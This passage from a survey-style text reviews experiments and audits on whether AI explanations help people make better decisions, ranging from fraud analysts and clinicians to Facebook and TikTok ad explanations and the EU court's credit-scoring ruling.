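Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. This is the leading account of when explanations help, and it does not depend on feedback. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a large maze. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there is no way through.

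Highlighted text can work in the same way. If the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence confirming this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can accept the answer. But suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening. Although the highlight may show exactly why the AI reached its answer, the reader has to read to the end, where the reviewer calls the film terrible, to tell whether the answer is right.

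Fok and Weld give two reasons why people rarely catch an AI's errors by inspecting its reasoning. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who spots the flaw may reject a correct answer. There are exceptions, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that relies on a mark outside the lung.

On this account, faithfulness matters less than much of the field assumes, at least for a single decision. If the AI solved the maze by some other method and drew the path afterwards, the path would be an unfaithful explanation, but users could check the answer with it just as well.

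Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the combination either didn't do better than both, or did so in experiments where the recommendation and confidence had been enough without an explanation.

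The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of their five successes, a study of the trivia game Quiz Bowl, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that study among those without complementary performance.

### Testing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues provide a better test because they varied how hard it was to check the AI. They assume that people weigh effort against reward. Accepting a recommendation takes no effort but risks a mistake, solving the problem takes a lot of effort, and checking an explanation falls in between. People should therefore check when checking is much easier than solving the problem and a correct answer is worth having. They have little reason to check an explanation that takes as long to read as the passage it explains.

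In five studies with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drawn path in an easy maze (10 × 10) | No difference from the recommendation alone |
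| Drawn path in a medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear difference, although they had predicted a reduction |
| Drawn path in a hard maze (50 × 50) | Lower than with the recommendation alone |
| Path written out as "left, up, right…" | Higher than with the drawn path in medium and hard mazes |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | Lower |

The drawn path also made people more accurate in hard mazes. The written directions contained the same information, but in an exploratory analysis they were no better than no explanation. So the effort of checking the answer mattered more than whether people could check it in principle. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

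The medium maze is a weak point for the theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the maze was not hard enough for the path to save much effort. That is plausible, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how much effort an explanation has to save, so one could explain away almost any similar failure in the same way.

The maze task was also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study had nothing as clear to look for. In a sample of comments from those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

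### Whether people check when they can

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people verify AI-generated answers to factual questions. People judged the answers more efficiently, without losing accuracy overall, when they could read either retrieved passages or explanations from a language model. This fits the verification account, but when the supporting information also recommended a decision, people relied on it too much and missed errors.

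In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people received an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They could open the two documents behind each verdict before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants overwhelmingly found the documents the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Explanations can therefore replace the checking they were supposed to make easier, especially when they are convincing but wrong.

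Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that an earlier study of such measures reduced over-reliance, but people also followed the AI less often when it was right.

Many decisions have no answer that anyone can verify at the time. No explanation can prove to the loan officer that Ruth will default, because that depends on future events, but the officer can verify some of the facts behind the prediction. If an attribution ranks missed payments highest, the officer can check that record first, and could learn by calling the creditor that one of the missed payments was somebody else's. An experiment that counted only whether officers predicted defaults correctly could easily miss this benefit. Tests with professionals doing their own work are more likely to detect it.

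## Evaluating explanations in the task they are meant for

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. At Ruth's lender, this would take loan officers away from their work. Researchers therefore often run a simpler test and assume that the explanation that does best in it will also do best on the job.

### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this assumption with a simulated AI that judged from photographs whether a plate of food contained more than a certain share of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

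In one online experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, then predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people decided about the food themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help from an AI. Everyone who got explanations saw one style in each half of the session.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding about the food: similar plates | Deciding about the food: ingredients |
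|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this style | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this style more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People's opinions of the two explanation styles reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, similar plates helped people overrule the AI's mistakes more often than ingredient lists did. This was the difference that mattered most, but it did not show up in people's scores on the prediction task. Asking them which style they liked after the real task would not have revealed it either, because they preferred the ingredient lists.

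Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when deciding about food they can ignore it and accept the recommendation. The ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have skipped the thinking and credited the AI for seeming competent. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

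The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But the study covers only one subject and two styles of explanation, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Explanations raised accuracy in the real task from 68% with the recommendation alone to 74%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model gives each payment a fraud score. The system automatically approves payments with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and analysts review the uncertain cases in between.

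The analysts reviewed past transactions from this middle band in three stages. They first saw only the transaction data. The second stage added the fraud score, and the third added an explanation listing the six inputs that had affected the score most. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models made of decision trees.

The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 60%, but this gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the size of the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 6 to 9 points.

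In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and three analysts, but made it more like the analysts' actual work. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the real review band. Analysts could also pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they normally would. They reviewed 500 transactions in each condition, up from 200 or 300. Two new conditions used placebo explanations, which listed either random inputs or irrelevant details such as the seconds in a timestamp.

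The biggest change was to measure mistakes in money. After consulting the analysts, the researchers estimated that letting a fraudulent order through costs the retailer three times the order's value. They estimated that blocking a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). They then divided the total cost of the analysts' mistakes by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in, including future business.

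Accuracy gives equal weight to approving a fraudulent order and declining a legitimate one, which can be very misleading when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were the same size on average, she would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, and the real analysts lost less than that in every condition.

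| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
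| Data, score and random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, although it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Most of the time saved came from analysts passing fewer cases to senior colleagues, since the researchers counted each case passed on as ten extra minutes. The real explanations improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed analysts down. Analysts did about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones.

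The analysts did, though, rate the information as much poorer when the explanations were placebos. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Yet LIME had the highest revenue loss in the table, although the difference in loss was not significant. A retailer that judged the explanations only by its analysts' confidence might well have chosen LIME.

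Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions "drastically different" from the earlier ones, but the results differed mainly for the score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. Neither experiment established that explanations improve decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say which of them reversed the result for the score.

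The analysts may also have been learning to ignore the explanations. They saw SHAP first and the placebos last, which could be why SHAP slowed them down more than random inputs did. In interviews, one analyst reported no longer using explanations that did not make sense, while another had carefully double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against other parts of the data, and to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier transactions.

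### Clinicians

In medicine, too, the AI's prediction has sometimes helped professionals much more than the explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each clinician assessed 65 images without AI, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of the model's training images.

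The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop was not significant (p = 0.6), and practice may have contributed, since everyone did the stages in the same order. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it. However, they normally estimate age by taking measurements rather than by looking at an image.

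Clinicians also varied widely around this average. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. But clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). This result gives more support for using users' ratings than the results on food and fraud do, although it comes from only ten people.

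*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw just the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and the prediction and confidence alone helped most.

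The study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, also shows why it matters who takes part. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Medical students on the same task followed wrong advice more often. But the physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

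In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma both with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. They were significantly more accurate with the explanations (p = 0.013), and there was no sign that the benefit depended on experience. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. Its system's explanations closely matched clinicians' own. Explanations in a specialist's own terms may be easier to use than a list of inputs, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

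### How much could any explanation help?

When explanations fail to improve decisions, the explanations may be poor, or people may already have been using nearly all the relevant information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases. They treat an explanation as information for a decision and measure its value by how much it improves people's decisions.

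In one example, a doctor chooses whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not doing a biopsy is worth 0.5 either way, so the doctor should order one whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5.

Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. Without any information about the individual patient, a biopsy is worth 0.3 on average, so the best choice is never to do one, for a payoff of 0.50. Now suppose that 40% of patients have a visible sign on their scan, and 65% of those patients have the disease. An ideal doctor orders a biopsy for everyone with the sign and nobody else:

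best expected payoff = 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.56

(Among patients without the sign, the probability of disease is (0.30 − 0.4 × 0.65) / 0.6, or about 0.07, so a biopsy would be a bad choice.)

The scan is therefore worth 0.06. Guo and colleagues call this the *theoretical value of explanation*, although it doesn't depend on any particular explanation. This value is the most that better use of the scan could add for someone who would otherwise know only how common the disease is.

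A real doctor already uses some of that information. Suppose she notices the sign in half of the patients who have it, and orders biopsies only for them. Her average payoff is 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.53. If a heatmap helps her notice the sign in 80% of the patients who have it, her average payoff rises to 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.548.

| Value | What it compares | In this example |
|---|---|---|
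| Theoretical | The best possible use of the scan, and no information about the patient | 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 |
| Human-complementary | The best possible use of the scan, and the best possible use of the doctor's own decisions | 0.56 − 0.53 = 0.03 |
| Behavioural | What doctors achieve with the explanation, and what they achieve without it | 0.548 − 0.53 = 0.018 |

The heatmap produced 60% of the improvement still available, but reporting only a gain of 0.018 would make it look almost useless.

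The behavioural value can also be negative. If the heatmap also led the doctor to order biopsies for patients without the sign, amounting to 5% of all patients, her average payoff would drop to about 0.526, which is lower than it would be without the heatmap.

All these values depend on the payoffs. If skipping the biopsy were worth 0.7, a 65% probability of disease would no longer justify doing one. The doctor's best choice would then be the same with or without the sign, so even a heatmap that pointed it out perfectly would be worth nothing for this decision. Surveys that ask people to rank the qualities of an explanation cannot show how its value depends on the payoffs.

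Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations.

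The other experiment was Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, in which explanations had made little difference to accuracy. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure. That is plausible, but they already knew the result, and predicting the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run yet would be more convincing.

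### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from the explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and prediction cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both. This reasoner knows how often each combination of information and outcome occurs, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

Write x for the inputs, ŷ for the prediction, z for the explanation and s for the unknown fact, such as whether the patient has the disease. By Bayes' rule,

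P(s | x, ŷ, z) ∝ P(z | x, ŷ, s) × P(s | x, ŷ)

Because x and ŷ determine z, the first factor on the right is 1 whether or not the patient is ill. The probability of disease is therefore the same with and without the explanation, and so are the best action and its expected payoff. In the biopsy example, an ideal doctor who sees the scan already knows whether the sign is there, so a heatmap that points to it leaves the probability at 0.65.

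The same argument applies to the prediction, which gives an ideal reasoner no new information if she has all the model's inputs. These results imply that predictions and explanations help people by making up for human limits, such as overlooking a sign or misjudging its importance.

Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. A doctor cannot use a heatmap to verify that a patient is ill, but it can still direct her to a sign that she knows how to interpret. The two positions are closer than they look, because Fok and Weld were explaining when people and AI together do better than either alone. An explanation can improve decisions without making the combination better than both.

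### When the unknown is a fact about the model

The proof assumes that the inputs and the prediction determine the explanation. This is reasonable when a doctor uses one fixed model and the unknown is the patient's health, but it does not hold for an auditor who wants to know what the model is doing.

Suppose a regulator knows that Ruth's lender uses one of two equally likely formulas: the one from Ruth's case, or the same formula with 5 extra points for men. Ruth scores 40 under both, so her details and score don't help the regulator work out which one the lender uses. But if half the applicants are women, a faithful attribution against the average applicant gives Ruth's sex 0 points under the first formula and −2.5 under the second, so the regulator can identify the formula from the attribution. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the explanation raises the regulator's expected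 payoff from 0.5 to 1, even though she already had the inputs and the prediction.

In the equation, s is now the choice of formula, and P(z | x, ŷ, s) is 1 under one formula and 0 under the other, so the step that led to the conclusion that the explanation was worthless no longer holds.

As Bordt and colleagues argued, a regulator who can run the lender's system doesn't need its explanations. She could enter Ruth's details again with the sex changed and see whether the score rose to 45, and she would then learn nothing new from the attribution. Without that access, she has to rely on the lender to provide a faithful attribution.

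Guo and colleagues apply their measures to an audit of this kind, although their proof doesn't cover it. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then randomly assigned each test prompt to one of them. The task was to judge from the prompt, the generated text and an explanation whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation described patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's internal activity. The two models could have different internal activity for the same prompt and text, so the explanation could give even an ideal reasoner new information.

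Three of these patterns contained nearly all the information available under the researchers' benchmark, but accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three patterns and 4 with five. The judge was another language model used in place of a person, so the experiment does not show how well human auditors would do.

The proof is therefore a strong reason to doubt that explanations give decision-makers facts about a case beyond what they could have found in the inputs, but it does not undermine the idea that explanations can help auditors and developers learn about a model.

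### What realistic tests cost

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments take a lot of time and money and could slow the development of new methods, which helps explain why they are rare. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched for user studies among 274 papers on healthcare applications. They rejected 84 because they had no user study, 19 because the AI was not real, and 18 because the participants lacked the relevant knowledge. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 review of biomedical imaging and sensing, found that none of the studies it included formally tested whether explanations improved users' trust or decisions. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a review of AI for hormonal diseases, calls explainability "an inspection layer, not a clinical endpoint" and says separate evidence is needed that it works in clinical practice.

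Realistic tests are especially expensive when the effect is small, because they need many patients. In the biopsy example, the heatmap improved the average payoff by 0.018. Researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 3,100 patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if doctors assessed the same scans with and without the heatmap, but they would then have to keep the doctors from remembering their first answers.

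Experts are also scarce. The three fraud analysts were the retailer's entire staff of analysts. Because these were too few people to assign to different conditions, Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned transactions instead. Their results can compare explanations for these three analysts, but can't show how other analysts would respond. This is a serious limitation, given how much the ten clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study differed. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used a significance level of 0.10, which makes false alarms more likely than the usual 0.05 does.

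Even a realistic test leaves out parts of the job. The analysts said they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes and that managers change their priorities, for instance around Black Friday. One found the experiment less stressful than live work. Some may also have checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would have time to on a normal day. The results might not hold after six months of use at the same retailer, and they are even less likely to hold for loan officers.

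Guo and colleagues recommend observing people without explanations before running a full experiment. If people already use nearly all the relevant information in a case, an explanation of the prediction can add little. Ruth's lender could first check how many mistakes in payment records its officers find unaided. If they find 19 out of 20, the lender can skip the experiment, but if they miss half, it would be worth testing whether an attribution that lists missed payments first prompts them to phone the creditor.

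## Explanations given by platforms and required by law

Ruth's lender can run an experiment before it gives its loan officers explanations. Social media companies and lenders already explain their systems to the public, by choice or because the law requires it. Researchers can compare these explanations with how the systems behave, but usually only from outside.

### Describing how a news feed works

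A platform can describe its system in general terms without giving the reason for any particular output. *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment on explanations of this kind for Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the site. The researchers compared several ways of explaining the ranking algorithm and measured how each affected people's beliefs and judgements about the feed.

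All the explanations made people more aware of how the feed works. They also helped people decide whether it is biased and whether they can control what they see. They did less to help people judge whether the feed's output is correct or its behaviour is sensible and consistent.

A likely reason is that these judgements require different information. Suppose Omar reads that the feed favours posts from people he often interacts with. He can work out that it treats his friends unequally, and that he could see more of his cousin's posts by liking them. But this description of the process doesn't show how the feed treated particular posts. To judge whether today's feed is correct, he would need to know which posts it left out. To judge whether it is consistent, he would need to compare how it treated many similar posts, or look at someone else's feed.

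Correctness is also harder to define for a feed than for a loan, which the borrower either repays or doesn't. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) mentions earlier work by Rader and Gray on what happens when a recommendation algorithm's designers and users want different things. A post that keeps Omar scrolling for another ten minutes may be a success for Facebook and a nuisance to him. Even a complete explanation of the ranking would not settle whose judgment of the post is right.

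Facebook does not publish its algorithm, so nobody outside the company could check whether participants' judgements about bias were right. The experiment shows that a description gives people a basis for an opinion about bias, but not that their opinions were accurate.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Explanations of single outputs are easier to check, at least for advertising, because anyone can buy an ad. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads on Facebook, chose who should see them, and compared those choices with the reasons Facebook gave the people who saw the ads.

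A Facebook ad reaches someone in three steps. Facebook first infers facts about its users, such as an interest in photography. The advertiser then picks the attributes it wants its audience to have. Finally, an auction determines which of the competing ads each person sees. At the time of the study, users could click "Why am I seeing this?" for an explanation of the advertiser's choices. They could also visit an Ad Preferences page to see what Facebook had inferred about them, but neither feature explained the auction.

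The researchers recruited 35 volunteers, mainly colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded the ads they saw and the accompanying explanations. They then ran 135 small campaigns for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, bidding about three times Facebook's suggested price to make sure the ads were shown. Ninety-six of them reached at least one volunteer. Some campaigns count towards more than one row in the table.

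| What the researchers chose | Campaigns | What Facebook's explanation contained |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three attributes that the person must have | 79 | Only one of them |
| Two attributes of the same type | 23 | The more common one |
| Attributes of different types | 61 | Demographics in preference to interests, interests to contact details, and contact details to behaviour |
| An attribute that the person must *not* have | 3 | Nothing about the exclusion |
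| No location | 65 | The person's current location, as a possible further reason |
| An attribute from Acxiom, a company that sells personal data | 3 | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute |

Andreou and colleagues call the explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading. They avoid calling the invented locations incorrect, because Facebook wrote only that there "may be other reasons" for the ad. They also don't believe Facebook meant to mislead anyone, and suggest that its system filled in the person's location when the advertiser had not chosen one.

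An explanation can reasonably leave attributes out, as every explanation does, but the most common attribute is usually the least informative one to keep. For example, 915 million Facebook users like video games and 659 million like photography. If an advertiser targeted people who like both, Facebook would mention only video games.

An advertiser could exploit this. Suppose a payday lender targets people whose behaviour suggests that they are short of money, and also requires them to use Facebook on a mobile device, which about two billion people do. Anyone who asks why they are seeing the ad will probably learn only that the lender wants to reach mobile users. According to Quartz, Facebook responded that it reviews every ad before it runs and aims to catch malicious advertisers then. This might well stop some of them, but the explanation would not help users spot an advertiser that Facebook's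 reviewers had missed.

Exclusions are harder to explain because an explanation attached to an output reaches only the people who get that output. If an employer keeps a job ad from people over 50, they have no button to click for an explanation. The people who do see the ad could learn about the exclusion if Facebook mentioned it, but they have less reason to complain.

Andreou and colleagues do not define a good explanation because they think it depends on the purpose. Someone checking for discrimination may need every attribute the advertiser chose, while someone who is merely curious might find that list overwhelming. Facebook gives a single reason, which suits the curious person better but is of little use for an audit.

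Only 14 people received the 254 explanations of the researchers' own ads, but the evidence that explanations are not always complete is still strong, since a single counterexample is enough to show it. The rule for choosing which attribute to mention is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from a limited number of combinations.

The study also describes Facebook as it was in 2018. Its parent company, Meta, has since moved towards using AI to find the audience for an ad, partly because new privacy protections, such as Apple's limits on tracking, left it with less data. If advertisers make fewer of the targeting decisions, an explanation of their choices probably accounts for even less of why someone saw an ad.

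### What Facebook disclosed about its inferences

The Ad Preferences page listed between 4 and 893 attributes for each volunteer, with an average of 247. About 4% of them changed each day, so a person who checked the page once a month would have missed many changes.

The page also gave reasons for the interests it listed. Andreou and colleagues collected 9,929 of these reasons and found 97% of them too vague to be useful. A typical reason was that the user had clicked on an ad related to the interest. It didn't specify which ad, so she could not tell what to avoid if she wanted Facebook to stop drawing such conclusions.

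The list was also incomplete. For 24 of the 35 volunteers, Facebook's ad explanations mentioned attributes that never appeared on the person's page, 205 in all. The page also contained nothing from data brokers, companies such as Acxiom that collect and sell personal data. Brokers supplied 45% of the attributes available to advertisers in the United States, including income level and net worth, which many people would probably most want to know about.

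### Which explanations people liked

Incomplete explanations can still satisfy people. For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (2018), Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area as they looked at ads on their own phones and computers. Only five already knew that some ads come with explanations.

Many advertisers explained their ads vaguely, for example by saying they had used the person's browsing activity. Twenty participants found such statements confusing, and six suspected that the advertisers were vague on purpose. Most participants preferred specific explanations, like one that gave an interest in personal finance, an age range and a location as the reasons for an ad. When interviewers asked whether they wanted more detail, such as which pages had revealed the interest, participants said they already had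 enough.

This explanation has the same form as those Andreou and colleagues tested, with one interest followed by an age and a place. Participants couldn't tell whether the advertiser had chosen other attributes, or had chosen a location at all. Their satisfaction is good evidence that the explanation was clear, but can't show whether it was complete.

Some participants did not want complete explanations. When participants designed ads aimed at people like themselves and then wrote explanations for the ads, six left out details they found creepy. One man had targeted his ad by age, interest in music, income and whether people rented their homes, but his explanation mentioned only age and music. He accepted that an advertiser might know his income but did not want the advertiser to tell him so. If a platform gave people only the explanations they liked, it would tend to leave out the data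 they found most sensitive.

Participants also looked at the interests that Facebook had inferred about them, which none of them had seen before. Many were wrong, but 23 participants looked for a way Facebook could be right rather than conclude that it had made a mistake. One man could not see why Facebook had listed Minneapolis, then decided it might be because he liked the musician Prince, who came from there. Seven people blamed themselves for not having given the algorithm better data. Participants also forgave flattering mistakes. A 30-year-old whom Facebook had classed as a baby boomer suggested she must come across as a mature businesswoman.

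Some people who had thought of advertising algorithms as powerful and perceptive stopped believing this after seeing wrong inferences about themselves. Eslami and colleagues call this "algorithm disillusionment". These people's new view was probably more accurate, and it came from seeing what the system had concluded about them rather than from a description of how such systems work.

The sample was small, so the exact numbers matter less than the reactions. The reactions suggest that people may not recognise errors in their data even when they see it. An error in Ruth's payment record should be easier to recognise than a wrong guess about her interests, because she knows which payments she missed.

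### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok introduced explanations after regulators began to require more transparency about feeds. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these explanations using sock puppets, which are accounts run by software instead of a person. The researchers knew everything each account had done, so they could tell when an explanation had to be false.

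TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything. Many other explanations conflicted with what the accounts had done. Some reasons were generic and always appeared, such as that a video was popular in the user's country.

This is a more serious failure than most of Facebook's, because TikTok gave the account a reason that could not have been true, while Facebook usually gave only one of several true reasons. The audit does not show where the false reasons came from. Perhaps a separate program writes them without access to what the ranking algorithm used, in which case the explanations would be post-hoc and unfaithful.

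The error was obvious because the sock puppet's history was empty. A real user who comments now and then would find the same explanation plausible, and might stop commenting to try to change her feed.

Explanations like TikTok's and Facebook's are only some of the cues a platform can give people about its algorithms. *Behind the Feed* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the cues that social media users encounter. Such a taxonomy could help researchers compare platforms, but they would still have to test separately whether each cue is accurate, as Mousavi and colleagues did.

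### Changing what a feed shows

Users can sometimes change a feed without understanding it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, tested how well people can steer TikTok's main feed. They created cloned accounts with identical histories, then had the clones behave differently towards videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Any later difference between the clones' feeds would show the effect of that behaviour.

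Both explicit and implicit signs of disinterest reduced the number of videos on an unwanted topic. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok had put the option where users would not expect to find it. But once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

Someone trying to give up gambling needs a control that works and keeps working more than he needs TikTok to explain its recommendations. An accurate explanation could tell him that he is getting betting videos because he watched similar ones to the end, and he might then scroll past them more quickly. In Rader and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped people decide whether they could control their feeds. But a person could decide that he can control his feed and still not know where to find the control, or that he has to keep using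 it.

### What the EU's highest court requires

Unlike a user who can scroll past a feed she dislikes, a refused applicant needs somebody to reconsider the decision. In the European Union, her strongest claim to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant.

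In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. An administrative court in Vienna held that the customer should receive at least the data behind the score, the formula, and the values that went into it, and then asked the EU court how to interpret the law.

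In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its judgment as requiring an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision.

- **The company must describe what it did with the person's data.** The passage that datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, quotes from the judgment refers to the "procedure and principles actually applied". A general account of how credit scoring works is not enough.
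- **The person must be able to understand it.** The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement by itself.
- **It can show how different data would have changed the result.** The Court treats this as a way of making the decision intelligible.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible explanation that doesn't match what the company's model did would fail, however well the customer understood it. The Court also judges an explanation by what the customer can do afterwards, much as Nyrup and Robinson do in their philosophical account. But the Court has fixed the explanation's purpose in advance, so a company can't decide that its explanations are only meant to help customers improve their scores.

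Ruth can work through her four-input formula in a minute, but a commercial score may use far more inputs, and people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments struggled with eight. The Court's view of formulas may therefore fit commercial scores better than it fits Ruth's. The judgment does not stop a company from supplying the formula along with an explanation that people can follow.

Suppose Ruth had applied to an Austrian bank that used the same formula. The bank could show how different data would have changed the result by giving her the counterfactual about income. She might misread it, and a bank whose interests were opposed to hers might choose it for that reason. If the bank also had to mention the missed payments, Ruth would have a reason to look at her payment record.

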